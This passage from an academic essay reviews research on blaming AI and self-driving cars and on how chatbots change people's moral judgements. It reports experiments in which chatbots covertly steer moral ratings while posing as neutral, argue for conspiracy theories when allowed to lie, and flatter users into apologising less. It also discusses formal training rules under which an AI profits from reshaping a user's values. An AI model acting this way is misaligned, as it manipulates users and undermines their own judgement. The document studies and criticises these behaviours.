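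In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) reviewed the research on punishing AI and found very little. They describe work by Lima and colleagues, whose participants wanted to punish AI systems but doubted that punishment would deter the systems or succeed as retribution. In another experiment, people gave up some of their own reward to reduce the reward of a computer that had divided money unfairly. They later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

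These results come closest to showing a wish to punish that has no appropriate target, because the people who had the wish saw the problem themselves. However, Lima's participants thought punishment might help to reform an AI system, which is a sensible aim if "punishment" includes correcting the system.

People seem able to blame machines without mistaking them for persons. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated a selection from 26 entities, including a rock, animals, AI systems and an adult human. Participants thought ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They gave a self-driving Tesla about as much moral responsibility as a chimpanzee, and less than a corporation. They rated Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, highest among the AIs for planning and self-control but relatively low for moral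 responsibility.

People can therefore hold a machine responsible without thinking it has feelings. Nguyen and colleagues found the same in 2026. About 36 per cent of their participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case, and this was at most weakly related to how much of a mind they saw in the AI systems they used every day. Two thirds of participants rated those systems' capacity for pleasure and pain at zero.

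It is also unclear what people mean when they blame "the AI". Awad and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking of the company, or may mean only that the machine caused the harm, as someone might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. Specialists also have trouble assigning responsibility. This was one of four main difficulties in making sense of AI that Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found when they interviewed 57 AI professionals for *Method, Mind, and Morality*. The professionals' ideas of what an AI is ranged from a passive tool to a "digital mind".

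If blaming a machine were only a way of blaming the company behind it, people should shift the blame to the company once they learn the machine cannot be at fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by telling participants that an AI is not a legal person and asking them to divide the fault again.

Three participants had initially divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way, with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company that deployed the AI, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, which gave the victim 12 per cent, the company 47 and the user 41. The third assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company received less blame than before.

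In 73 per cent of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this came from keeping the other shares in proportion, as one of the three did. But in 27 per cent of cases, the victim or the user received more than their proportional share. A campaign to persuade people that machines cannot be guilty might therefore correct one mistake but leave an injured person with more of the blame, and perhaps with less compensation.

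### Demands for safety

People's clearest error in this research is overrating their own driving. For *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 Americans in total. In one, the typical participant thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In another, the typical participant claimed to drive more safely than 76 per cent of the country. Only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many of these people must have been wrong.

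Only 11 per cent of participants would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. Those who thought most highly of their own driving demanded the most safety, which suggests that overconfidence led people to demand more.

In May 2018, two months after Herzberg's death, Shariff and colleagues tested whether people set a high safety standard for self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. They told half of their 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves. This group placed their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others, and became willing to ride with less safe human drivers. But correcting their overconfidence did not detectably lower the standard they set for self-driving cars.

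In the same study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, but accepted a human driver who was safer than 68 per cent. Asking more of the car is a mistake if a passenger cares only about arriving alive. But a passenger may also want a driver who can explain a decision, or may distrust the safety figures. Shariff and colleagues point out that measuring a small safety advantage reliably would take billions of miles of driving.

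The mistake could lead to avoidable deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation RAND that introducing self-driving cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. They suggest that advocates might do better to talk less about safety and more about convenience. That might sell more cars, but it would not correct people's view of the risk.

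These studies asked about hypothetical cars, and opinions may have changed with experience. The newer evidence is limited. In 2026, the Himeji fire staff rated their trust in self-driving vehicles at an average of 3.3 out of 7, but only one of them had ever used a driverless service.

Vivid news of rare crashes may add to people's fear of self-driving cars. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and none of those deaths received nearly as much attention as Herzberg's. The share of Americans who told the American Automobile Association that they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in October 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018. Shariff and colleagues think such coverage inflates people's sense of risk, but did not test this.

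Some of that rise may have been reasonable. People knew little about the technology, so they could learn more from the first pedestrian death in a testing programme than from one more death caused by a human driver, which would have added almost nothing to what they knew about human driving. Investigators also went on to find serious failings at the company. To separate the effect of vividness from the effect of information, researchers would have to give two groups the same facts and show only one of them the dramatic pictures.

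People also react strongly when something meant to protect them does harm. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. The higher damages could be a fair response to a broken promise of safety. But participants also preferred a vaccine that failed 2 per cent of the time to one that failed 1 per cent of the time and itself caused harm 0.01 per cent of the time. That choice leaves them less safe unless the harm is far worse than the disease.

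### What would show that blame is mistaken

A survey can show that people blame a machine, but showing that they are wrong to do so requires a separate standard of correct blame. Arithmetic can show that drivers are overconfident, but there is no such simple standard for blame. Kneer and Christen think it uncontroversial that holding an autonomous system morally responsible makes no sense, so they regard their participants' ratings as misplaced. Altehenger and Menges think people have a reason to blame such systems, so they could accept the same ratings.

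Without a standard for how much blame is correct, inconsistent judgments can only partly show where people go wrong. Participants in Awad's studies blamed a car less for the same mistake when its partner was human. If the partner is irrelevant, they blamed the car too much in one case or too little in the other. The ratings cannot show which, or whether the partner is irrelevant. Someone might argue that a car designed to rely on a human deserves less blame than one designed to work alone.

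Many people on different sides of the debate agree that blame should depend on who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Researchers could test whether people's blame does depend on this. They would first give people a short news report of a death involving a self-driving car and ask how much they blame each party, whether they want anyone punished and whether they want an explanation. Each person would then read one of three investigation findings, chosen at random: that the company could have prevented the death, that the backup driver could have, or that nobody could. Everyone would then answer the questions again.

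Some participants could also learn a detail that should make no difference, such as the car having a friendly face. Others could learn that the company had saved money by sending out one employee instead of two, with the chance of preventing the crash kept the same. This would isolate the effect of the profit motive, which earlier studies have not done.

Nguyen and colleagues came close to this design by asking the same people to assign fault before and after learning a new fact, but that fact concerned the AI's legal status, not who could have prevented the harm. Participants also had to divide 100 per cent of the fault, so they could shift blame but not reduce the total. A better study would give each party a separate scale starting at zero and, as Leib and colleagues did, require participants to give something up to punish.

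If people shifted their blame to whoever could have prevented the death, and mostly stopped blaming anyone when nobody could have, companies would do better to publish the facts of a crash than to soothe the public. If people still paid to punish someone after learning that nobody could have prevented the death, Kraaijeveld would have much stronger evidence that the wish to punish misfires. In either case, the participants would be strangers reading about a death, and a bereaved family might react differently to the same findings.

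## Evidence on how AI changes people's moral judgements

Someone who reads about a fatal crash can ask a chatbot who is to blame, and the answer may change their mind. People who judge such a change by how it came about will care whether the chatbot gave reasons or bypassed the person's reasoning.

Most of the large experiments concern political opinions or belief in conspiracy theories. The most direct experiment on moral judgement is small and is not about machines, so applying its results to blame for crashes takes some guesswork.

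### Five minutes with a chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a student on the hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They had 13 seconds to rate how immoral the behaviour was, from 1 to 9, and another eight to rate how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same behaviour again.

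In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to shift the participant's rating. Its instructions were to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5, argue for strictness if it was below 5, and pick a direction at random if it was 5. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight behaviours again.

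Their ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. When it argued for leniency, the average immorality rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of the 47 had rated any behaviours low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Their average rating for those behaviours rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings barely changed after the neutral chats.

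These were changes of degree. On average, participants still rated the behaviour they had first condemned as fairly bad and the behaviour they had first excused as just below the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

The chatbot had less influence on punishment. Straight after the conversations, participants' punishment ratings had shifted slightly more towards the chatbot's position than after the neutral chats, but this difference had disappeared two weeks later. Arguments for leniency did not detectably reduce the punishment people wanted. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 3.9 and then to 4.3, but only the last figure was detectably higher than the first.

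The chatbot's instructions concerned immorality and did not mention punishment, which may explain the weaker effect. People may also come to think an act less wrong and still want someone punished for it. If so, a chatbot might persuade a cyclist's family to judge a carmaker less harshly while they still want a prosecution. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on punishment.

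### Pushed towards the middle

The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, which meant pushing them towards the middle of the scale. People who rate something in 13 seconds and then think about it for five minutes might move towards the middle whichever side the chatbot took. The neutral chats cannot rule this out, because participants spent them talking about cats and dogs. A better comparison would be a conversation about the same behaviour in which the chatbot set out both sides.

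Extreme ratings also tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, because some were extreme partly by chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this using behaviours that participants had rated above 5 before a neutral chat. Those ratings did not change straight after the chat, so this tendency does not explain the chatbot's immediate effect. But by the follow-up these ratings had fallen too, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Part of the gap had therefore closed, so the evidence that the chatbot changed people's ratings is stronger than the evidence that the change lasted.

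Choosing the direction at random would have let the researchers separate the chatbot's influence from both of these effects. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study of technical judgement. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For four choices about the analysis, and for the recommendation itself, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option, and the specialists did not know it had been assigned a side.

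The specialists followed the agent 86 per cent of the time on the four choices about the analysis, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the specialists were persuaded or just went along. Either way, the specialists could give respectable reasons for their actions, and a coin flip had determined which reasons they heard. People might do the same when assigning blame, since a backup driver's inattention and a company's poor supervision can both be good reasons for anger.

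### A hidden aim with open reasons

Teng and colleagues published their chatbot's instructions, which described it as a coach with a "neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was steering the conversation. To make people stricter, it was supposed to bring up foreseeable harm, the duties that come with a role, and better options the wrongdoer had ignored. To make them more lenient, it was supposed to bring up motives, the pressure of the situation, and whether the damage could be undone. It was also supposed to admit when the facts were uncertain.

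All of these considerations are relevant to how wrong something is, and participants could see, weigh and reject each of them. But they weren't told the chatbot's aim or warned that it was choosing which reasons to mention. Someone who rated the manager's conduct at 7 would hear points in his favour, while someone who rated it at 3 would hear points against him. People have less cause to ask what an adviser has left out when they believe the adviser is neutral than when they know it has taken a side.

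This chatbot would therefore count as manipulative on accounts that define manipulation by concealment, even if every reason it gave was good. It would also count as manipulative on Klenk's account, because its side was chosen based on a number and it would have argued the opposite to someone else.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone even when they notice that person trying to change their mind, and it is unclear what "convincing" means for a chatbot that talks about pets. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a much better test, but the published procedure does not include such a question.

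### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that open argument by a chatbot moved people more than covert argument, which is evidence that a chatbot's power to persuade does not come from hiding its aim. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

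Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, while the open conversation was entirely about it, so the difference doesn't show that concealment weakens an argument. Teng's chatbot also hid its aim, but it had its listener's attention on a single question for five minutes. The amount of argument people hear on the subject seems to matter most.

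The result is still a useful guide to ordinary use. A carmaker that paid for a chatbot to insert favourable remarks about driverless cars would probably change few minds, because most people seldom discuss driverless cars with a chatbot. It would be more likely to persuade people like Ana, who raise the subject themselves and are upset about it. A one-point shift could also matter in a close vote if the chatbot had millions of users.

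Ordinary answers may have even less effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with the same models chatting informatively about political topics. Arguing for a side changed people's opinions, but the informative chats had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots that haven't been told to persuade anyone, although the experiment does not cover years of use.

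Telling people about an AI's aim does not fully protect them either. Velez and colleagues' open conversation is one example, and Teng and colleagues cite another study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's views on social issues even after researchers had warned them of the bias. A little teaching may help more, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports.

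People who object to hidden aims should therefore argue that concealment takes away a person's chance to discount what they hear, whether or not they would have used it. This is a better argument than claiming that hidden aims are especially powerful.

### Many claims, true and false

The reasons that AI systems openly give are often very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. In one study, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn large bonuses. People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters moved these ratings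 about 8 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI moved them about 13 points more.

The AI's lead seems to have come from giving more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost at once. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

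*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of evidence by changing the instructions of an AI that talks people out of conspiracy theories. When the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, it became much less effective. When they removed the instruction to persuade but let it present facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by about 12 points, not detectably different from the usual result. Asking for shorter replies roughly halved their length and removed about a third of the claims but did not detectably weaken the effect, so more claims may help only up to a point.

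In these experiments, AI changed minds largely by offering what looked like reasons. Listeners mostly could not tell good reasons from bad ones, so this should not reassure people who care about how minds are changed. In Hackenburg's studies, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

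In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it, and allowed the systems to lie. The systems could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it, and trusted AI more afterwards.

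In the same experiments, large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy than for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

Conspiracy theories are about facts, but much blame depends on facts too. Suppose a chatbot invents three earlier crashes and tells a user that a backup driver caused them. If the user then blames the driver for a real crash, she is responding to a reason that would be good if it were true. Her blame is unfair even though nothing has bypassed her reasoning.

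### When people stop arguing back

Giving people many reasons may also leave them less able to weigh any of them, since 37 claims are too many to check in 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast replies may have given people less opportunity to question what the AI said.

People may also resist persuasion less because they know they are talking to a machine. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, although an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

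In pilot studies, people said that an AI can't hold an opinion, or that its opinion is fixed, so there is little point in trying to change it. This influence is hard to classify because the arguments were open and the AI didn't stop anyone from replying, yet people were more persuaded for a reason unrelated to the quality of the arguments. People might also argue back harder about a brother's injury than about when to go to the gym.

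### From opinions to actions, and back again

Moral responses can include actions, such as starting a campaign or refusing to ride in a driverless car. In their last study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people £1 that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

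The arguments that best change people's opinions do not always change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by much of the same team, had found that AI could move people to act, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. They add that information-heavy conversations were less effective at prompting political action. The gap between immorality and punishment ratings in Hong Kong may be a small example of the same mismatch. A survey of how angry people feel might therefore be a poor guide to whether they will act.

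Most of the change in opinion also fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation.

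Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than ordinary social influence, but they did not test any human persuaders. Hackenburg's follow-up offers some support, since a little of the AI's effect remained while no detectable effect remained from the human persuaders. It also shows that much of the effect can disappear after the two-week period that Teng and colleagues studied. If a change in values has to last to count, few of these experiments have shown one. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day might hear the argument again before the first effect wears off, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

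### Flattery and the readiness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how flattery from chatbots affects people's readiness to accept blame themselves. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

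In an experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel of this kind and imagined being the person in the wrong. They then read either a flattering reply from an AI or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. Those who read the flattering reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

Another 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering version ended up about 1 point more sure that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Participants still thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

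Both versions of the experiment compared a flattering AI with a candid one, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the candour. In the second version, nobody independently judged who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have been right to think they owed no apology. Cheng and colleagues also measured whether people intended to make amends, not whether they did.

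Even so, flattery fits the idea of influence that bypasses reasons better than Teng's chatbot does. It tells people what they would like to hear and leaves out the person best placed to object. An engineer might ask a chatbot whether she should have reported a faulty sensor before a crash. If the chatbot assures her that she did her best, without mentioning the victim's family, they may never get an apology.

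*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* seems to point the other way. It reports that when researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views, it only made them less confident, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. Teng's results are compatible with this, because the chatbot always pushed against what the person had first said. Cheng's participants, by contrast, grew surer of themselves when the AI agreed with them. This may be because people have more to gain from reassurance about a quarrel with a friend than about housing policy. Or Cheng's flattering chatbot may have had little effect, and the candid one may have made people doubt themselves.

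### Moral verdicts in everyday use

In experiments, researchers decide in advance what the AI will argue. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what happens when people bring their own problems to an AI. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. AI models classified the conversations so that the researchers could look for patterns without reading users' messages.

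Among other things, they rated conversations for their potential to distort the user's value judgements. They rated a conversation "none" if the AI helped the user work out their own values and offered several perspectives, "moderate" if the AI had become the user's judge of right and wrong, and "severe" if the user systematically handed over moral judgement, for example by saying that they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance.

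Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were much more common in conversations about relationships and personal lives, about 8 per cent of which had at least moderate potential to distort the user's values, beliefs or actions. In the typical case involving values, the user asked the AI to judge somebody they knew, and it did, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users seldom objected to these judgements.

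These AI verdicts are a form of blame, and the AI has usually heard only one side. A user who asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative is in much the same position as someone who asks about a crash after reading only one company's press release. But asking for a verdict isn't harmful in itself, since people also ask friends and priests for moral advice and sometimes learn from it.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish the potential for distortion from actual distortion, which they define as a value judgement that is not authentic to the person's values. Suppose a man asks whether he was unfair to his sister, and the AI tells him he was. He has learned something if he sees that this follows from what he already believes about fairness, but if he accepts it only because the AI sounded sure, his judgement may not be his own. A transcript might not show which of these happened.

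Because people's values rarely appear in a transcript, the researchers looked for signs that something had gone wrong, such as a user who returned to the conversation and expressed regret or resentment. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, including some in which people had sent a message the AI drafted and then felt that the words were not theirs. They detected no actual distortion of values.

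That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Someone may regret a decision months later and never tell the chatbot. More importantly, we can't use regret to tell moral learning from successful manipulation. A man whose values a chatbot has thoroughly changed may not regret the change, just as a man who has come to see that he was unfair will not regret seeing it.

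The classification also has limits. The AI classifier came within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. The study assessed each conversation separately, so it could not detect slow changes in a person's views over a year.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Cheng's participants also liked flattery. Companies that train their models on this kind of feedback may reward the behaviour that these researchers worry about. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score Claude's answers during training, they found that it neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged answers that took over a person's judgement.

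### How to tell whether reasons did the work

These studies can measure whether people's judgements changed, by how much, and whether the change was still there later. Researchers can also test whether an AI needs facts to persuade by removing them from its replies. It is much harder to tell whether people weighed what they heard. Asking them is not enough, since most of Herdagdelen's specialists gave the agent's reasons without mentioning the agent.

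Researchers could learn more by telling people afterwards what the AI had been trying to do and what it had left out, then asking for their judgement again. If Teng's participants still rated the manager more leniently after hearing the case against him, researchers would have better grounds for thinking that the reasons that moved them stood up to scrutiny. If their ratings returned to where they started, the change had come mostly from the AI's selection of reasons. Some people might overcorrect because they were annoyed at being steered, so a comparison group should hear the missing arguments without learning about the hidden aim.

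Another test would vary how good the reasons are. People could read a story about a driverless car that injures a cyclist. An AI could then tell some of them that the company had tested the sensors thoroughly, and tell the others, at the same length and in the same friendly tone, that the company had won a design award. Only the first fact bears on whether the company was at fault. If both messages calmed people equally, the AI would be bypassing their reasoning, even though everything it told them was true.

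Researchers would need a different method to find changes that an AI prevents. Ammann worried partly that people would lose the chance to change their minds, as when an assistant shows an angry man only the stories that keep him angry. If researchers measured his views before and after he used the assistant, they would find no change and might conclude that it had no influence. To see the effect, they would have to compare him with similar people who used a different assistant, over a period long enough for some of them to reconsider.

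## Whether approving of a change afterwards can justify it

When an AI changes how people assign blame, their endorsement (their considered approval of a change in their own values) does not prove that the change was legitimate, because the change itself may have caused them to approve. A person who is less angry than before may be glad of it only because the anger has gone, and using that approval to justify the change would be circular. A patient's thanks can settle doubts about a hip operation because the operation does not alter the patient's values.

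### Two sets of values, one crash victim

Suppose a driverless car has broken Rosa's hip, and she is furious with the company that runs it. Her chatbot can leave her anger alone or soothe it. By her original values, leaving it alone scores 6 out of 10 and soothing it scores 2. If the chatbot soothes her, her values will change so that soothing scores 9 and leaving the anger alone scores 3.

| | Score by Rosa's original values | Score by her values after soothing |
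|---|---|---|
| Leave her anger alone | 6 | 3 |
| Soothe her anger | 2 | 9 |

If the chatbot goes by Rosa's original values, it should leave her anger alone, because 6 is more than 2.

If the chatbot aims for the highest approval from whoever Rosa becomes, it should soothe her, because she would rate her treatment 9 if soothed and 6 if left alone. But the soothing itself produces the higher rating, and a chatbot that followed this rule could raise it further by making Rosa more enthusiastic about being calm, even if nothing else in her life improved. The rule also compares ratings from two different judges, Rosa soothed and Rosa left alone, and a 9 from one may not mean more than a 6 from the other.

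A more cautious rule allows the chatbot to change Rosa only if the change is acceptable under both her original values and the values she would have afterwards. Leaving her anger alone is better under her original values, so the rule forbids the chatbot from soothing it.

The veto looks less attractive in another case. Martin blames immigrant drivers for every crash he hears about. A chatbot could talk him out of this prejudice, and he would be glad afterwards, but he would rather keep his opinion now. If his scores match Rosa's, the veto protects his prejudice, and so does the rule of going by his original values. Counting only later approval would let the chatbot help Martin, but it would also let the chatbot soothe Rosa when the company deserves her anger.

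### Glad whatever happens

People often decide what to do by predicting what they will later be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman describes choosing between seeing a film and working on an unfinished paper, and deciding to work because she would be glad of it the next day. This seems sensible, but it would not be sensible for her to take a drug that warped her perceptions so that she made terrible choices and was happy with them.

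Harman argues that later gladness can mislead people even when it is reasonable. A girl who has a baby at fourteen will love her child and be glad that it exists, but she should still have waited. Her gladness comes from a love that did not exist when she made the choice. Similarly, Rosa might meet her husband at a support group that the chatbot recommended. She could reasonably be glad of everything that led her there, even if the chatbot had no right to manage her anger.

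Another of Harman's examples is closer to a change in moral responses. A woman who likes challenging authority considers joining the army reserves. She knows that the army would make her more respectful of authority and that she would come to value the change. Harman thinks this prediction gives her no good argument for joining.

Changing somebody else in this way is harder still to justify. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses an old French circus clown who told television viewers that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the father was obviously wrong to do it, even if he could have predicted this gratitude. She argues that such reasoning considers only the future that one choice would create. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the son would presumably have been glad of that too. Howard therefore asks people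 who decide for others to consider how those others would feel in every relevant future. By this test, Rosa's predicted approval does not favour soothing, because she would also be glad to have kept her anger if the chatbot had left it alone.

Howard also discusses a case from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist forces a treatment on a patient to make her give up a philosophical belief. The psychiatrist says this is permissible because she will be glad, but the only reason he can give for her being glad is that he will have treated her. Rawls thinks her later approval is irrelevant. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses it too quickly, since the patient may come to have reasons for her new belief that she can defend independently of the treatment. All values have causes, so having a cause does not by itself discredit a value.

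### Eight rules for an AI that can change its user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the situations the AI may face, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward for every step. The AI looks for the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected total reward. In the standard version, the rewards represent what a person wants and never change.

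Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge what happens. The AI's actions can change this state as well as the outside world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can score any event, even one that happens while the person is in a different state. The model can therefore represent that Rosa, while angry, dislikes the idea of being happily calm later. They call the model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP).

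Often no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Designers then have to choose which reward functions to judge policies by, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight options.

| Rule | Whose values judge the AI | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end | The AI can do anything that wins the person over by then |
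| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | The AI may stop the person outgrowing those values |
| Natural shifts | The values the person would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI cannot help the person do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's values at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how they develop | The AI may have almost nothing left that it can do |
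| Myopic reward | The person's values now, looking only one step ahead | Tricks that work at once, such as clickbait, still pay |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | The designer must know which values are correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have, each with a veto | The AI may have to do nothing |

Judging each moment by the person's values at that moment seems fair, because that is the person who lives through it, but it can reward an AI for changing those values. Suppose Rosa's chatbot chooses each day between leaving her anger alone and soothing it. Leaving it alone scores 6 a day. Soothing it scores 2 on the first day, which is still judged by her original values, and 9 on each later day. Leaving it alone is ahead by 12 to 11 after two days, but soothing is ahead by 20 to 18 after three. Carroll and colleagues prove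 a general result of this kind. If an AI can change a person irreversibly, and can get a higher average reward after the change than it could without changing them, then changing the person is the best policy for an AI that plans far enough ahead.

They think recommendation systems trained to collect clicks over a long period come close to this rule. The usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, is more like judging by final values. It can reward a chatbot for flattering raters or hiding information from them.

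Even an AI that serves only a person's initial values may end up changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

ParetoUD is the full version of the veto that protected Rosa. It allows a policy π only if EU(π) ≥ EU(π₀) under every set of values the person could reach, where EU is the expected total score and π₀ is doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one for which no other passing policy scores higher under one set of values without scoring lower under another. This rule allows influence that everyone involved would welcome, which may include good teaching, but for Rosa and Martin it allows only inaction.

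No cleverer rule of this kind would solve the problem, as two of the paper's examples show. Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it turned him into a believer, he would want more of them. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. When she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only the scores and the possible changes must treat them alike.

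A fuller description could distinguish such cases. For Rosa, it would include whether the company could have prevented the crash, which strongly affects whether she should calm down. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant.

### Five conditions on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a veto would too often require an AI to do nothing. Like Verbeek, they think influence is inevitable, so designers should limit it rather than try to remove it. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's identity and deepest values. They propose that an AI should try to improve people's well-being over time, subject to five conditions.

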